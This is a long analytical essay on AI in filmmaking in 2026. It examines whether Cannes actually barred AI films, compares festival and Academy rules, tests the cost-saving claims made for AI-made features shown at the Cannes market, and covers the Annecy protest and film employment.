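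Technical records can help. C2PA, an industry coalition, has developed signed data that travels with a file and can record whether a camera, a person or an AI model produced it. But Human Provenance in Film's *How the standard works in practice* says these records are lost when distributors convert a film between formats, which they do repeatedly. According to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, companies that sign the EU's voluntary code also promise tools for detecting AI-generated content. If such a tool finds a mark, that is good evidence of AI, but an image with no detected mark may still come from a downloaded generator that doesn't add them.

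An auditor with access to the production could do better. Someone who had painted a background would normally have sketches, layered files and earlier versions, and an effects company would have invoices for the hours worked. Several groups want to sell or award this kind of assurance. The Human Made Mark puts a numbered mark in the credits of each film it verifies, according to Skwigly, an animation magazine. Its early supporters include the cinematographer Dan Laustsen and the production designer Tamara Deverell, both of whom worked on del Toro's "Frankenstein". Proudly Human, an Australian auditing firm, also plans to move into film. It is one of eight organisations with competing "AI-free" logos, according to PhotoWorkout's *Eight Organizations Race to Create a Universal ‘AI-Free’ Logo for Creative Work*, and audiences are unlikely to learn what each one checks.

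The crew may be the best check on a large lie. Dozens of people would know if a film had no set builders or its lead actor never turned up, and any of them could tell a reporter. But perhaps only the person who used a noise filter would know that it relied on AI, and even they might not. A producer can therefore vouch for "no generated images or voices" much more credibly than for "no AI". Del Toro's ban on AI in the 3D version of "Pan's Labyrinth" is also only partly checkable. He can ask the people who worked on it whether they decided the depth of each shot themselves, but to be sure they used no AI at all, he would need to know about every program on their computers.

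## Whether Cannes barred AI films from competition

Several outlets reported in 2026 that Cannes had banned AI from the competition for the Palme d'Or, but an Associated Press report in Newsday said that the festival was "issuing no decrees banning AI from film selections — for now". The evidence supports the Associated Press. Iris Knobloch, the festival's president, had made a speech defending human creation, and journalists later described the speech as a ban.

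### Knobloch's speech of 9 April

Knobloch spoke at the announcement of the Official Selection, and the festival posted a recording online, according to the Festival de Cannes' *On-demand* (2026). In Film Comment's English version, she said the festival was defending "the freedom of creation for all human beings, but only for human beings", and added, "A movie is not just a patchwork of data, it's a personal vision."

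Other English versions have "an assembly of data" instead of "a patchwork". They also quote her as saying that AI imitates very well but will never feel or, in some versions, will never feel "deep emotions". The differences suggest that she spoke in French and that several people translated her.

A producer could not tell from these sentences which films the festival refuses. Soderbergh could say that the Lennon documentary, including its AI images, was his personal vision. Film Comment took Knobloch to be distinguishing the use of AI tools from the use of AI to generate the stories themselves. This reading is plausible, since she must have known that Soderbergh's film was on the list, but the quoted words do not mention tools.

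### How the speech became a ban

The first reports did not mention a ban. Brăteanu's *The Cannes Film Festival will not allow artificial intelligence to influence cinematography*, a Romanian news summary from the same afternoon, reports that Knobloch acknowledged AI had already entered the creative process but refused to let it dictate the industry's norms. The headline already went further than her reported position, because no festival can stop AI from influencing cinema.

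By 26 April, Booth (2026) had written in *Cannes AI film festival raises eyebrows*, a report for The Guardian, that the festival had "banned the emerging technology from its Palme d'Or competition". He supported this only with Knobloch's remark about imitation and deep emotions. He may have had other information, but he also got several nearby details wrong. He dated the ban to the previous week, although Knobloch had spoken 17 days earlier, and said the festival was in its 76th year when it was about to hold its 79th edition.

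McTaggart repeated the claim in The Telegraph on 11 May, with the same translated quotation. Her article also uses Booth's phrase "upstart AI film movement", so she probably took the claim from him without confirming it separately.

By late summer, descriptions of the ban had become more detailed. *Cannes Drew the Line on AI Films* (2026), a blog post by someone who makes an AI-assisted anime series and sells software for filmmakers, describes a "specific, narrow line". It says a film is ineligible for the Competition if generative AI drives the script, the visuals or "principal performance synthesis", while sound restoration and ordinary effects are allowed. This is more precise than anything Knobloch is known to have said, and none of it is in the festival's regulations. A reader could easily mistake the post for a summary of an official document.

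### What the regulations contain

None of the 14 articles in the Festival de Cannes' *2026 Regulations Official Selection feature films* mentions AI. To be eligible, a film must be less than a year old and must not have played outside its home country, at another international festival or on the internet. A Competition film must also have a release in French cinemas. The festival's submission conditions, in *SUBMIT A FILM*, specify file formats and subtitles but allow any shooting equipment, from small video cameras to 35mm film.

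The dates also make a ban less likely. Producers had to register by 13 March and deliver their films by 23 March. If Knobloch first announced a rule on 9 April, at the event where the festival revealed most of its selection, it came more than two weeks after the delivery deadline.

Frémaux's statements are also inconsistent with a ban. In March, Keslassy (2026) asked him whether AI worried him in a Variety interview, *Cannes Chief Thierry Frémaux on Hollywood Cutbacks, Festival Politics and Industry Upheaval*. He replied that it would become "normalized and integrated just like other technologies before it". But he also said that AI could be another form of piracy and that writers and actors were right to fear its misuse.

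On 11 May Frémaux went further and said that the festival had been ready to watch a film made entirely with AI. McTaggart reports that Frémaux did not name the film and that nobody submitted it. "We would have watched the film," Frémaux said, either to turn it down or to say "maybe". (McTaggart writes that the jury would have watched it, but he must have meant the selection committee, because the jury sees only films already selected.) This suggests that the rules did not exclude such a film, since selectors would then have had no reason to consider it. However, Frémaux did not promise to select it or say that it could have played in Competition.

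### A rule, a preference or a statement of values

The requirement that films in Competition be released in French cinemas is an example of a rule at Cannes. It is written down, producers know about it before they enter, and the festival enforces it even when that is inconvenient. The rule has kept Netflix's films out of the Competition for years, although Frémaux said after this year's festival that the company's return "would be a major event".

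A preference guides the selectors but doesn't bind them. When Keslassy asked Frémaux whether he would again put a first film in Competition, for example, he answered, "We'll do so if the opportunity arises." Knobloch's speech was a statement of values, which commits the festival to even less because it describes what the festival cares about and leaves open what it will do in a particular case.

The selectors may also have had an unwritten preference against AI. A news report from the end of the festival, *The film industry is structuring itself* (2026), states that none of the 22 Competition films used AI, though some other films in the Official Selection did. It does not explain how anyone established this. If the claim covers noise reduction and similar tools, even the films' producers may not know whether it is true.

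Even if none of the 22 films contained generated images or voices, that would be weak evidence of a preference. Frémaux expected nearly 3,000 features, and outsiders do not know how many used generative AI. If one in fifty did, a committee that ignored AI would choose 22 films without any about 64% of the time. If one in ten did, this would happen only about 10% of the time, and a preference would be a much better explanation.

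Article 2 gives the festival "sole discretion" over the selection, so Frémaux can turn down every AI film without a rule, but he can also accept one. A director who spent two years on an AI film could therefore reasonably enter it under the present regulations. If there were a ban, the director would waste the entry fee, which is €90 with tax for an uploaded video file. A ban would also force the festival to define AI and check for it, which is difficult for the same reasons that "No AI Used" labels are hard to verify. Cannes avoids that work by relying on discretion, but filmmakers have to guess whether it would accept an AI film.

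### Where AI did appear

Soderbergh's documentary is the clearest case of AI in the 2026 Official Selection, but its place outside the Competition does not show that AI kept it out. In the Festival de Cannes' *Thierry Frémaux reflects on the 79th edition in an interview with Variety* (2026), Frémaux talked about "finding the right place for each film" and mentioned the "experiments" of Soderbergh and Ron Howard in Special Screenings. The Competition is also mostly fiction, so a documentary built around a radio interview would have been an unusual choice however its images were made.

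The second film often mentioned is "L'Objet du délit", a comedy drama by the French director Agnès Jaoui about a production of "The Marriage of Figaro". Sortiraparis' *Cannes film festival official selection 2026 guide* (2026) confirms that it played out of competition, and the Festival de Cannes (2026) published a photograph of Jaoui arriving for the screening on 22 May. The claim that she used AI rests on *Cannes Drew the Line on AI Films*, which does not say what she used it for. Since the same post describes a rule that does not exist, her use of AI should count as unconfirmed.

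One of Cannes' official competitions, the Immersive Competition, openly accepts AI. The festival launched it in 2024 for works such as virtual-reality experiences. The Festival de Cannes' *Catalogue officiel 2026* (2026) lists artificial intelligence among the "cutting-edge technologies" that these works use, alongside virtual reality and video mapping. So even the looser claim that Cannes keeps AI out of its competitions is wrong. The Immersive Competition does not award the Palme d'Or, and most people who reported a ban probably didn't have it in mind, but Knobloch is president of the whole festival.

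### The partnership with Meta

Cannes announced its first deal with Meta on the day Frémaux said that the festival stood with "everyone whose job could be negatively impacted" by AI. Newsday reported that Meta had set up in the Majestic, a grand hotel on the seafront.

Critics had begun accusing the festival of inconsistency before the deal. Film Comment wrote that Cannes-watchers were "quick to jump on" Knobloch's speech when Soderbergh's film followed it. AFP later reported Paul Laverty's attack on the owners of AI companies alongside the new sponsorship. Neither Knobloch nor Frémaux appears to have answered the charge directly. In the interview after the festival, Frémaux praised festivalgoers for helping Cannes withstand "the acceleration of social media" and "the growing pressure of money", although the festival had signed a deal with the owner of Facebook and Instagram a few weeks earlier.

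In the festival's defence, newspapers criticise companies whose advertisements they print, and there is no sign that Meta influenced which films Cannes chose. Frémaux also asked for AI to be controlled, not abolished, and a festival can take money from a company while wanting Parliament to regulate it.

But the two commitments are very unequal. Meta gets several years of association with the most prestigious film festival in the world, while the artists got a pledge with no rule or money attached and no known conditions on Meta. Cannes could, for example, have asked Meta to publish a list of the films its video models were trained on, or to pay for the training of young effects artists, but it has not said that it asked for anything like this. The festival has so far done more for Meta than for the artists it promised to support, though the charge of hypocrisy is too strong.

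### The rules for 2027

*Festival de Cannes 2027 : ouverture des inscriptions des films* (Souvestre, 2026) reports that entries for the next festival, which runs from 11 to 22 May 2027, opened on 17 November. Producers have until 15 March to enter features. As of early December, there is no report of a new AI rule for features.

The Festival de Cannes' *Regulations 2027 La Cinef* (2026), which sets the rules for the festival's film student competition, contains no clause on AI, though it excludes documentaries, films over an hour long and films already shown at major festivals. A student competition is a reasonable place to expect an AI clause, because students have little money, which makes AI especially tempting, and a festival worried about the craft dying out might want them to learn it without AI.

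Directors' Fortnight's summary of the conditions for 2027 does not mention AI either. Other festivals are under pressure to take a side. On 12 June the association Les Intervales published an open letter urging the Annecy animation festival to "take a position on generative AI" (Choppin, 2026, *Festival d'Annecy 2026 : une tribune appelle les organisateurs*).

Frémaux had said in May that AI "requires legislation". On 14 October the CNC, the state agency that helps pay for French films, adopted binding conditions for funding projects that use AI. It has since written them into its general funding rules, according to Satellifacts' *CNC : le RGA intègre les règles d'octroi des aides* (2026). The conditions are not a law and do not limit what Cannes may show, but they will matter more to many French producers than anything Knobloch says, because the CNC helps decide whether a film gets made,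 before any festival judges it.

### What other institutions decided

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, published new rules in early May. Newsday reported that the Academy will consider only performances "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" for acting nominations. Otherwise, AI tools "neither help nor harm the chance of a nomination".

The Academy therefore has a firm rule on a fairly easy question, whether a person gave the performance, and leaves the rest to its voters. The word "demonstrably" means producers must prove this, which they can do with footage from the set. The Academy does not have to decide how much AI makes a film an AI film. Peter Jackson fears that voters now mistake characters like Gollum for AI. The rule should reassure him, since Andy Serkis demonstrably played Gollum, though voters may still not vote for Serkis.

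The World AI Film Festival, by contrast, made AI its subject. It met in Cannes on 21 and 22 April and drew nearly 5,500 submissions from more than 80 countries, according to *Cannes Drew the Line on AI Films*. The Cannes Film Festival received fewer feature submissions, but the two figures are hardly comparable if many of the AI festival's entries were short films. Booth, who attended, found the films strange. They showed men with fish scales erupting from their necks, a heroine whose heart beat outside her body and many armies of tanned men. This was the festival's second edition and its first in Cannes, though Booth called it the first overall.

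The official catalogue of the Cannes Film Festival includes, in its first few pages, a preface favorable to AI by Charles Ange Ginésy, the head of the local département, which launched the AI festival. Ginésy praises the AI festival as a success and writes that AI "does not replace artistic sensitivity" but becomes a new instrument for it. His preface is a politician's greeting and does not set Cannes's policy on AI.

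*Cannes Drew the Line on AI Films* reports that Urbanworld, a New York festival devoted mainly to filmmakers of colour, created a separate section for AI films, called the "AI Sidebar", with The New School, a New York university, and that the Writers Guild of America East ended its sponsorship of the festival in July after 12 years. Urbanworld's founder, Stacy Spikes, called the guild's decision "a very slippery slope" and argued that fewer filmmakers would enter festivals like his if guilds started policing the tools they use.

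Spikes has a point about who may lose, since filmmakers without rich backers have the most to gain from cheap tools, and Urbanworld exists to help people the industry has overlooked. But the guild was free to stop sponsoring a festival that promoted something many of its members consider a threat to their work, just as the festival was free to choose its programme. The guild's withdrawal did not stop anyone from using AI or showing the results.

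Separate awards did not prevent objections at SATO 48, a small festival in Missouri, either. It allowed generative AI this year but barred films that used it from competing for the same awards as the others. According to the same post, about 10% of the filmmakers withdrew anyway. Some of them evidently objected to sharing a festival with AI films at all.

### One film under each rule

A hypothetical ghost film has a human director, screenwriter and cast, except that a digital replica of a dead film star plays the grandfather. The star's heirs have agreed to this. AI generated most of the scenery. The film is new and has a French distributor.

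| Policy | Could the film take part? | What it could win |
|---|---|---|
| Cannes regulations for 2026 | Yes, if the selectors invite it | Any prize in the Competition |
| The Cannes "ban" in *Cannes Drew the Line on AI Films* | Probably not in Competition, because of the scenery | Nothing from the main jury |
| Academy rules | Yes, if it meets the other conditions | Any award it qualifies for, but no acting nomination for the replica |
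| World AI Film Festival | Probably | Its prizes, with the AI as an attraction |
| Urbanworld's AI Sidebar | Probably | A screening, in a section that has cost the festival a sponsor |
| SATO 48's approach | Yes | Only awards kept separate from those for other films |

Knobloch's speech is not in the table because it gives no answer. The director clearly has a personal vision, so the film might pass Knobloch's test. But if creation is "only for human beings", Knobloch might object to a grandfather that no actor played.

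The written regulations provide for a Best Actor award but do not require the actor to be human or alive, so they would not stop the jury from giving it to the replica. A jury is unlikely to do that. If one tried, the festival would have to rely on Article 13, which lets it settle cases that the regulations do not foresee.

A dispute over consent would be more likely. Suppose a granddaughter of the dead star says during the festival that she never agreed to the replica. Under Article 5, the producers must guarantee that they have the rights to show the film and that they respected the "integrity and dignity" of everyone who contributed to it. But the festival cannot judge a third party's complaint, and it cannot withdraw the film over one without an enforceable French court decision. The same article lets the festival withdraw a film after an "exceptional event", a term the article does not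 define. Unless the festival read that term broadly enough to cover her complaint, the premiere would go ahead.

Cannes could close the first of these gaps by adopting the Academy's sentence about human performers. The festival would then be making a commitment to actors, and Frémaux could still say "maybe" to a film made entirely with AI.

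## AI companies and cheaper films at the Cannes market

AI companies came to the Marché du Film to sell both tools and films. Several of the films came with figures on how much money AI had saved. People claimed all week that the film industry was becoming less afraid of AI, and both the figures and the crowds at AI events supported that claim.

### The market's AI programme

Guillaume Esmiol, who runs the market, came from digital media and start-ups rather than film sales. In an interview with Roxborough (2026), *Cannes Market Goes Beyond Film Sales With AI, Creator Economy Focus*, he described it as three markets in one, for finished films, knowledge and projects that need money. He wanted its AI sessions to explain the technology, discuss copyright disputes and present "real, concrete use cases" from films. He called the main event the "AI for Talent Summit" rather than just an "AI summit"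 because he did not want to talk about AI replacing creativity.

The summit, in its second year, ran on the mornings of 15 and 16 May. It was open only to invited senior film and technology executives, according to Marché du Film (2026), and covered production, responsible use and education. Esmiol's list of speakers included Darren Aronofsky with James Manyika of Google, Xavier Gens, people from Nvidia and OpenAI, and the head of the film school La Fémis. Executives who buy AI tools could therefore hear from the companies that sell them, but probably few of the artists whose jobs were in question attended.

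The market also had an "innovation village" of more than 1,000 square metres beside the port. It had offices for technology companies and a large stage for virtual production, in which actors perform in front of computer-generated settings. Other companies held their own events. For example, the AI company NewHollywood.com invited about 100 people to a yacht to hear from filmmakers who use AI.

Stephen Follows, a film-industry analyst, counted the conference sessions in three years of market schedules. Follows (2026), in *What does the Marché du Film 2026 programme say*, gives these figures, from which the shares follow:

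| Year | Conference events | Events that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 260 | 27 | 10% |
| 2025 | 239 | 21 | 9% |
| 2026 | 243 | 31 | 13% |

The number of AI sessions rose by almost half from 2025 but was only four higher than in 2024. The topics changed more. In 2024 speakers discussed what AI might mean for filmmakers, while one session in 2026 was on "How AI Agents Give Top Sales Teams an Unfair Advantage". Follows suspects that the market likes panels partly because sponsors pay to put their executives on them. If so, the number of sessions also reflects how much AI companies spend on publicity.

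About ten days before the market, Follows found no OpenAI speaker on the schedule. Esmiol named the company shortly afterwards, so the market may have added the speaker late. Most of the AI companies Follows found make tools specifically for film, such as Respeecher, which worked on the voices in "The Brutalist".

The market had 16,000 participants, up from just over 15,000 in 2025. Follows accepts the figure in *Nine takeaways from the 2026 Cannes Marché du Film* (2026) but suspects that the market "has more spectators" rather than more trade. AI was more conspicuous in the second week partly because film traders had left. Some buyers and sellers went home as early as Saturday 16 May, according to Screen Daily (2026), and people working in AI and virtual production took their place, with more than 20 technology sessions in the market's last four days.

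### Doug Liman's film on a bare stage

The most expensive AI film on offer was "Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi", a thriller by Doug Liman, who directed "The Bourne Identity". Casey Affleck plays Craig Wright, who says he invented Bitcoin, although a British court has ruled that he did not. Gal Gadot plays a journalist who investigates him. Acme AI & FX, which produced the film, promoted it as the first "fully-generated" AI feature of studio quality.

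A reporter visited the set in March for TheWrap's *Inside Doug Liman’s $70 Million AI-Made Movie*, and Liman described the process at a Google conference in May, which PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, reported. The two accounts give this sequence:

1. The production designer and his team drew and modelled the sets much as usual, then gave their pictures to an AI program, which generated versions of each location.
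2. The cinematographer planned the lighting of each scene inside the program.
3. The actors performed in a former car showroom in London that the crew had wrapped in grey screen and lit evenly. They had real costumes and props, and real stairs and platforms, but no finished sets. Filming took 20 days.
4. AI artists supplied rough pictures of the surroundings during editing, so that Liman could judge a scene before finishing it. He rewrote and reshot some scenes that did not work.
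5. The program generates the final settings and lighting around the filmed actors.

The term "fully-generated" is misleading because the actors performed on camera. Liman said he would not use computer-generated performances, and the producer Ryan Kavanaugh told TheWrap that "the performances are the performances". But No Film School's *Doug Liman Just Shot a $70M AI Thriller in a Gray Box* reported that AI would also "tweak" the actors' lips, faces and movements to avoid reshoots. An earlier British casting notice said AI might "adjust" some performances, according to Tangermann.

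The lighting complicates Kavanaugh's claim. The crew lit the actors evenly, so the program has to add the shadows of a Las Vegas casino or an Antarctic afternoon to their faces afterwards. Putting half of a face in shadow can make it look guilty. Software will therefore have changed how the actors look in nearly every shot, even if it leaves their timing, voices and expressions alone.

Gadot said she wanted AI to have nothing to do with her performance, as Loving (2026) reported in *Gal Gadot Defends Starring in AI Movie With Casey Affleck*. Rather than rely on the producers' general assurances, she had her lawyers spend six months going through every AI scenario they could think of, legal work that an actor with two lines in the same film could hardly afford.

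### The claimed saving of $230 million

The film cost $70 million. Kavanaugh says that the producers budgeted a conventional version at more than $300 million, mostly because the script has about 200 locations. (Liman later spoke of 150 cities.) On those figures AI saved at least $230 million, or 77%. The percentage depends heavily on what the conventional film would have cost:

| Cost of the conventional film | Saving at $70 million |
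|---|---|
| $300 million | 77% |
| $140 million | 50% |
| $100 million | 30% |
| $70 million | None |

No Film School doubts the $300 million figure because budgets of that size normally go to superhero films and "Avatar" sequels, not to a thriller about a journalist. Liman's own "The Bourne Identity", which also sends its characters across several countries, cost only about $60 million in 2002, or roughly $110 million in today's money. Compared with the adjusted figure, the saving would be about 36%, which is still large.

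Kavanaugh called the conventional version "obviously unproducible". Nobody was going to spend $300 million on this script, so using AI did not save $230 million. A producer without AI would have asked Liman to cut most of the locations, which is how films normally stay within budget. At the Google conference, Liman described such a negotiation, in which a director asks for Las Vegas and gets a conference room in the basement of a London hotel. AI gave him many more locations than he could otherwise have afforded, though audiences will have to judge whether this makes the film better.

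The film's cost and crew size should both be compared with those of the same alternative film. The production employed 107 actors and 154 crew members, of whom 100 worked on the shoot, and planned to use 55 AI artists during 30 weeks of post-production. TheWrap calls this roughly normal for an independent feature but says a major blockbuster can employ thousands. If the alternative was a $300 million blockbuster, the film avoided hiring hundreds or thousands of people. If the alternative was an ordinary independent film, it put few people out of work, but most of the claimed saving disappears.

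The producers have not published a breakdown of the $70 million budget. The AI artists probably account for only a modest part of it, since 55 people working for 30 weeks at $5,000 a week each would cost about $8 million. Stars' fees, computing and developing Acme's methods could account for much of the rest. Acme plans ten more films, which may be considerably cheaper if this budget includes a lot of development. No Film School asks whether this film is really a $70 million demonstration for studio executives.

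Buyers at Cannes saw a ten-minute preview, and Liman said the response was strong. His estimate for post-production had fallen from 40 years at the start of the project to three years in early spring, and in May he told the Google audience that the film was six months from delivery. Those six months ended in late November, and no sale or release date has been reported, so there are no reviews or box office figures to compare with the film's cost.

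### "Hell Grind" and its half-million-dollar budget

Higgsfield, a San Francisco company that sells access to AI video generators, produced "Hell Grind," a 95-minute fantasy about four thieves who open a portal to the underworld. A team of 15, most of whom worked together in Almaty, Kazakhstan, made the film without cameras and generated all the characters with AI. Alex Mashrabov, Higgsfield's chief executive, told Screen Daily that it cost less than $500,000 and that a comparable conventional film might cost around $50 million.

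*Hell Grind* had a private preview by the old port on 16 May and a screening at the Olympia cinema on 21 May. The festival organised neither event. A festival spokesperson said the film was not in the official programme, according to King of Computer Media's *Behind the Scenes of Hell Grind, the First AI Feature Film* (2026). Some headlines still said it had premiered at the Cannes Film Festival. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* compared that claim to a band hiring the back room of a pub in Glastonbury and saying it had played "at Glastonbury".

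The film cost $500,000, or about $5,260 per finished minute. Computing took $400,000 of that, or about $4,210 a minute, according to the company's press release, which The Philippine Herald published as *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*. If the remaining $100,000 all went to the team, each person received about $6,700, which is reasonable pay for two weeks but very little for a feature film.

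Higgsfield's "14 days" covers only the generation of the images. The filmmakers had developed the idea and the script over several years, Mashrabov said, and it is doubtful that a budget of this size paid them for that time. The $500,000 may also exclude other costs:

- **Software:** Higgsfield used two of its own models, and someone paid to develop them.
- **The price of computing:** No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* takes the budget to be what the clips cost, "or would cost", on Higgsfield's platform. An outside producer might pay more or less.
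- **Rights:** The film also used Seedance 2.0, the ByteDance generator that Hollywood companies accused of copyright infringement in February. A distributor might want a guarantee against lawsuits, which costs money.
- **Release:** Selling a film to the public can cost far more than $500,000.

The $50 million comparison has the same weakness as Kavanaugh's. Director Aitore Zholdaskali needed ten years to get his first conventional feature made. Without AI, he would realistically have made a much smaller film or faced another long wait, not directed a $50 million fantasy. AI benefited him by letting him attempt this kind of story at all.

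The production still required a lot of work. For the first 25 minutes, the team generated 16,181 clips and used 253 shots, or about one for every 64 clips. Each clip ran for about 15 seconds, according to Creative Bloq, while the average finished shot lasted about six. The team therefore discarded roughly 160 minutes of footage for every minute it kept. Prompts were often around 3,000 words long and had to include instructions such as "no floating props". Mashrabov compared the process to a slot machine because scenes with several characters could take hundreds of attempts.

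The team rejected almost everything it made, which partly answers Guillermo del Toro's complaint that nobody chooses what is in a generated image. But the pace supports his warning about time. At the same rate, the whole film would have needed about 61,500 clips. Fifteen people working for 14 days would each have had to deal with more than 290 a day, or one every two and a half minutes in a twelve-hour day. That is enough time to notice errors such as a sixth finger or a sword that changes hands, but not to spend a month designing a monster and realise that it should have no face.

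Higgsfield has since put the first 22 minutes online. It has announced no box office results, and most of the published praise comes from people with a stake in the project. Chuck Russell, who directed "The Mask", said he was "now a fan", but his new company has a partnership with Higgsfield.

### Jon Erwin's "Moses"

Jon Erwin made the least dramatic claim and had the most conventional customer, Amazon. He had used AI tools to make the biblical series "House of David" for the company, and had just finished "The Old Stories: Moses", starring Ben Kingsley, for it too. He told TheWrap that AI had halved the time and the budget. The first episode took three months instead of six, including one week of filming.

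Halving the cost is more believable than cutting it by 77% or 99%, and Xavier Gens reported a similar saving on the effects for "Under Paris". But Erwin did not give a budget in dollars or name the production he was comparing it with. Biblical epics may also be unusually well suited to AI, because they need large crowds and ancient cities that a television budget rarely covers. A drama with a small cast and an ordinary setting has far less to save. Erwin also benefits if other producers believe his figures, because he has developed his own software and gives tutorials on it. Amazon could settle the question by publishing what it paid for each series, but that seems unlikely.

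### Did attitudes soften?

TheWrap summed up the mood at Cannes as "Curiosity Wins Over Fear". The people who told its reporters that attitudes had changed, or supplied the evidence for it, had something to sell:

- Scott Mann, who said that the industry now accepts AI technologically, sells dubbing and consent tools through Flawless.
- Todd Terrazas, who has seen interest "explode" in two years, co-founded AI on the Lot, a conference about AI in film.
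- Lawrence Grey, who said that people criticise AI publicly but privately consider it inevitable, co-founded Acme and produced Liman's film.
- Alan Pao, who is already working with Disney, runs NewHollywood.com and has developed an AI screenwriting tool.

The sellers may be right that acceptance has spread, even though they have an interest in saying so. Terrazas said that attendance at his conference had doubled from 600 to 1,200 and that he expected 2,000 in June. People spend time and money to attend, so this is better evidence than a remark at a party. But Erwin was surprised that other producers were not yet using methods he had worked out years ago, which suggests that acceptance may not have spread as far as the sellers say.

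People can also become more curious about AI as they grow more afraid of it. "I am afraid but I am playing with it," Gadot said in August, adding that people would either work with AI "or be out of the game completely". Someone like her would count as curious at a conference even though she came because she was afraid, so the attendance figures don't show how many attendees like AI rather than feel they have no choice but to use it.

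A steady stream of buyers went to the Majestic hotel to see Liman's film. A distributor benefits from a low production cost only if the seller charges less for the film, and buyers at the market complained about high asking prices. Fionnuala Jamison, who runs the French sales company mk2 Films, said buyers wanted great filmmakers "on top of their form" and an obvious way to market the film. The standout sale in Screen Daily's account was "Club Kid", a film from the Official Selection that A24 bought for a reported $17 million. So far, there is evidence that buyers have watched AI films, but not that they have bought any.

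Follows has no AI tool to promote, and his account is more careful than those of the sellers or their critics. After a week of conversations, he concluded that people in the market accept AI "as an analyst, not an author". They openly discussed using it to simulate focus groups, compare audiences, write marketing copy and draw storyboards, but would not say "in polite company" that AI might create the film. He also tracked how often the trade papers' daily Cannes editions mentioned new technologies from 2019 to 2026, and found that AI has lasted, unlike NFTs and the metaverse. His findings support a narrower version of the claim, that people have grown comfortable with AI for office work and preparation.

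Follows lost count of the start-ups offering to turn scripts into storyboards or do other preparatory work, but there were more than twelve. These services appeal more to executives than to some artists. A producer may see them as analysis, but making storyboards is a storyboard artist's whole job, as the dispute over Martin Scorsese's endorsement showed a month later.

Some filmmakers are instead limiting their use of technology. Five German directors presented a new version of Dogma, the Danish movement of the 1990s that made films under strict rules, and a British version is planned. One of the Germans, İlker Çatak, was researching his film without the internet, as the rules require. The revival began the year before with five Nordic directors and is still small, but Netflix is helping to finance the Nordic films, so at least one large company sees some value in films made this way.

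### The protest at Annecy

Reactions to AI at the Annecy animation festival, held from 21 to 27 June in the French Alps, can be compared from year to year. In 2024 the audience booed a film that used generative AI. In 2025 an international coalition of animation unions met in Annecy and declared AI an emergency for their industry. If attitudes were softening generally, the reaction in 2026 should have been milder.

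The Dutch director Hisko Hulsing brought "Danse Macabre", a short anti-war film, to Annecy's official competition. He estimates that about 100 people walked out before it started, and some of those who stayed were already booing. Many wore matching stickers against generative AI, according to Cartoon Brew's *Annecy Defends Hisko Hulsing After AI Protest Disrupts ‘Danse Macabre’ Premiere*. Hulsing responded by raising his middle finger.

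Hulsing met most of the conditions that moderate critics of AI set. He combined hand-painted artwork and 3D animation with models trained on his own oil paintings, and he explained his process in interviews and a video. He used no actor's likeness without consent and copied only his own style. The complaint about training data may still apply, because artists who train models on their own work usually start from an existing generator trained on other people's pictures. But that technical detail was probably not why people booed before the film began. Some of them evidently reject any generative AI in animation, so better consent and disclosure would not win them over.

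Marcel Jean, the festival's artistic director, called the protest a "witch hunt" against artists who were open about their methods, though he said he understood the worries about jobs and copyright. He added that AI "is not going away tomorrow"; Demi Moore had said something similar in Cannes. Hulsing found it sad that nobody was talking about the film's subject.

The protest does not show what most people at Annecy think. Hulsing's estimate of 100 protesters, the only one available, would be about half of one per cent of the roughly 18,400 badge holders. Lang (2026), in *Hope, AI, And Indies*, found the general mood optimistic, but the optimism was about independent artists finding new ways to fund their work and reach audiences. Lang listed AI among the industry's difficulties, as something "creating more problems than solutions". Euronews' *It's good to talk* (2026) also described fear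 over AI in the industry. The difference in mood between Annecy and the Cannes market is unsurprising, because animators draw and model the things that generators now produce, whereas many people at the market buy such work.

Hulsing shares some of the protesters' fears. For years he spent one day a week drawing storyboards for advertisements, which helped pay for his own films. He told Cartoon Brew that he has lost that job.

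### More films or fewer workers

Supporters of AI argue that lower costs will create work because producers will make more films. Liman told the Google audience that the film business is "broken" and makes only a quarter as many large-budget films as it used to. His AI company, 30 Ninjas, has hired experienced editors who were out of work, and screenwriters who now generate shots. He also had more parts for actors than usual, and refused when his line producer wanted to cut the cast to 70.

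These are real jobs, but they do not show the overall effect on employment. Any new company starts by hiring, even one whose product reduces hiring elsewhere. On Liman's set, the usual lighting crew had nothing to do. An unemployed editor can learn to generate shots, but that may be harder for an electrician who carries lamps. The 55 AI artists were not necessarily people who had lost work on other films. The actors may have gained parts but worked fewer days, since the whole shoot took only about three weeks.

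A simple calculation shows how many more films the industry would need. If AI removes a share *s* of the paid work from each film, producers must make 1/(1 − *s*) times as many films to keep the total amount of work the same. If the paid work falls in line with the claimed savings:

| Reduction in paid work per film | Films needed for every 100 made now |
|---|---|
| 30% (Liman's film against a $100 million thriller) | 143 |
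| 50% (Erwin's series) | 200 |
| 77% (Liman's film against $300 million) | 429 |

"Hell Grind" is a much harder case because 80% of its budget went on computing. If half of a $50 million film's budget normally goes on wages, it would take at least 250 films like "Hell Grind", each with at most $100,000 for wages, to pay people the same $25 million.

Audience demand, as well as money, limits the number of films. The market already hosts more than 1,500 screenings and 4,000 projects in development each year. Esmiol says that in some countries box office is still below its level before the pandemic, and that distributors there find it harder to buy films or pay as much as they did. Twice as many films would compete for roughly the same audience. Cheaper production could still help by making films profitable with smaller audiences. A drama in Kazakh that costs a tenth as much needs far fewer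 viewers, and someone like Zholdaskali might then make one every year instead of waiting ten years. This is the best argument for more films, though directors and writers would benefit most.

Erwin told TheWrap that AI is "the only way to bring jobs back to LA". Productions have left Los Angeles for places with lower wages and generous tax breaks. A film that needs one stage and no travel could in theory be made there, but it could also be made anywhere else with a stage and computers. Liman filmed in London and Higgsfield's team worked in Almaty. Acme has a base in Los Angeles, but it is building a studio in New York and plans others in Vancouver and Spain.

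Mikhail Kumarov, one of the directors of "Hell Grind", said that "the future is one person making a whole film", like a novelist or a manga artist. He means this as a promise of freedom, and it may be one for a writer with a story but no money. But it is hard to reconcile with Grey's assurance that AI "doesn't replace the human component". A company can truthfully say that its film needed people even if it needed only 15 instead of several hundred.

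Film employment was falling before AI could have caused much of the decline. The number of film and sound workers in Los Angeles County fell from about 142,000 at the end of 2022 to about 100,000 two years later, when video generators were still too poor for most professional work. Strikes, cuts in streaming budgets and the move to cheaper locations explain most of that drop. Filming on location in the city fell by roughly another 16% in 2025, according to FilmLA, the office that handles permits. Part of the later decline could be due to AI, but these totals don't separate its effect from other causes.

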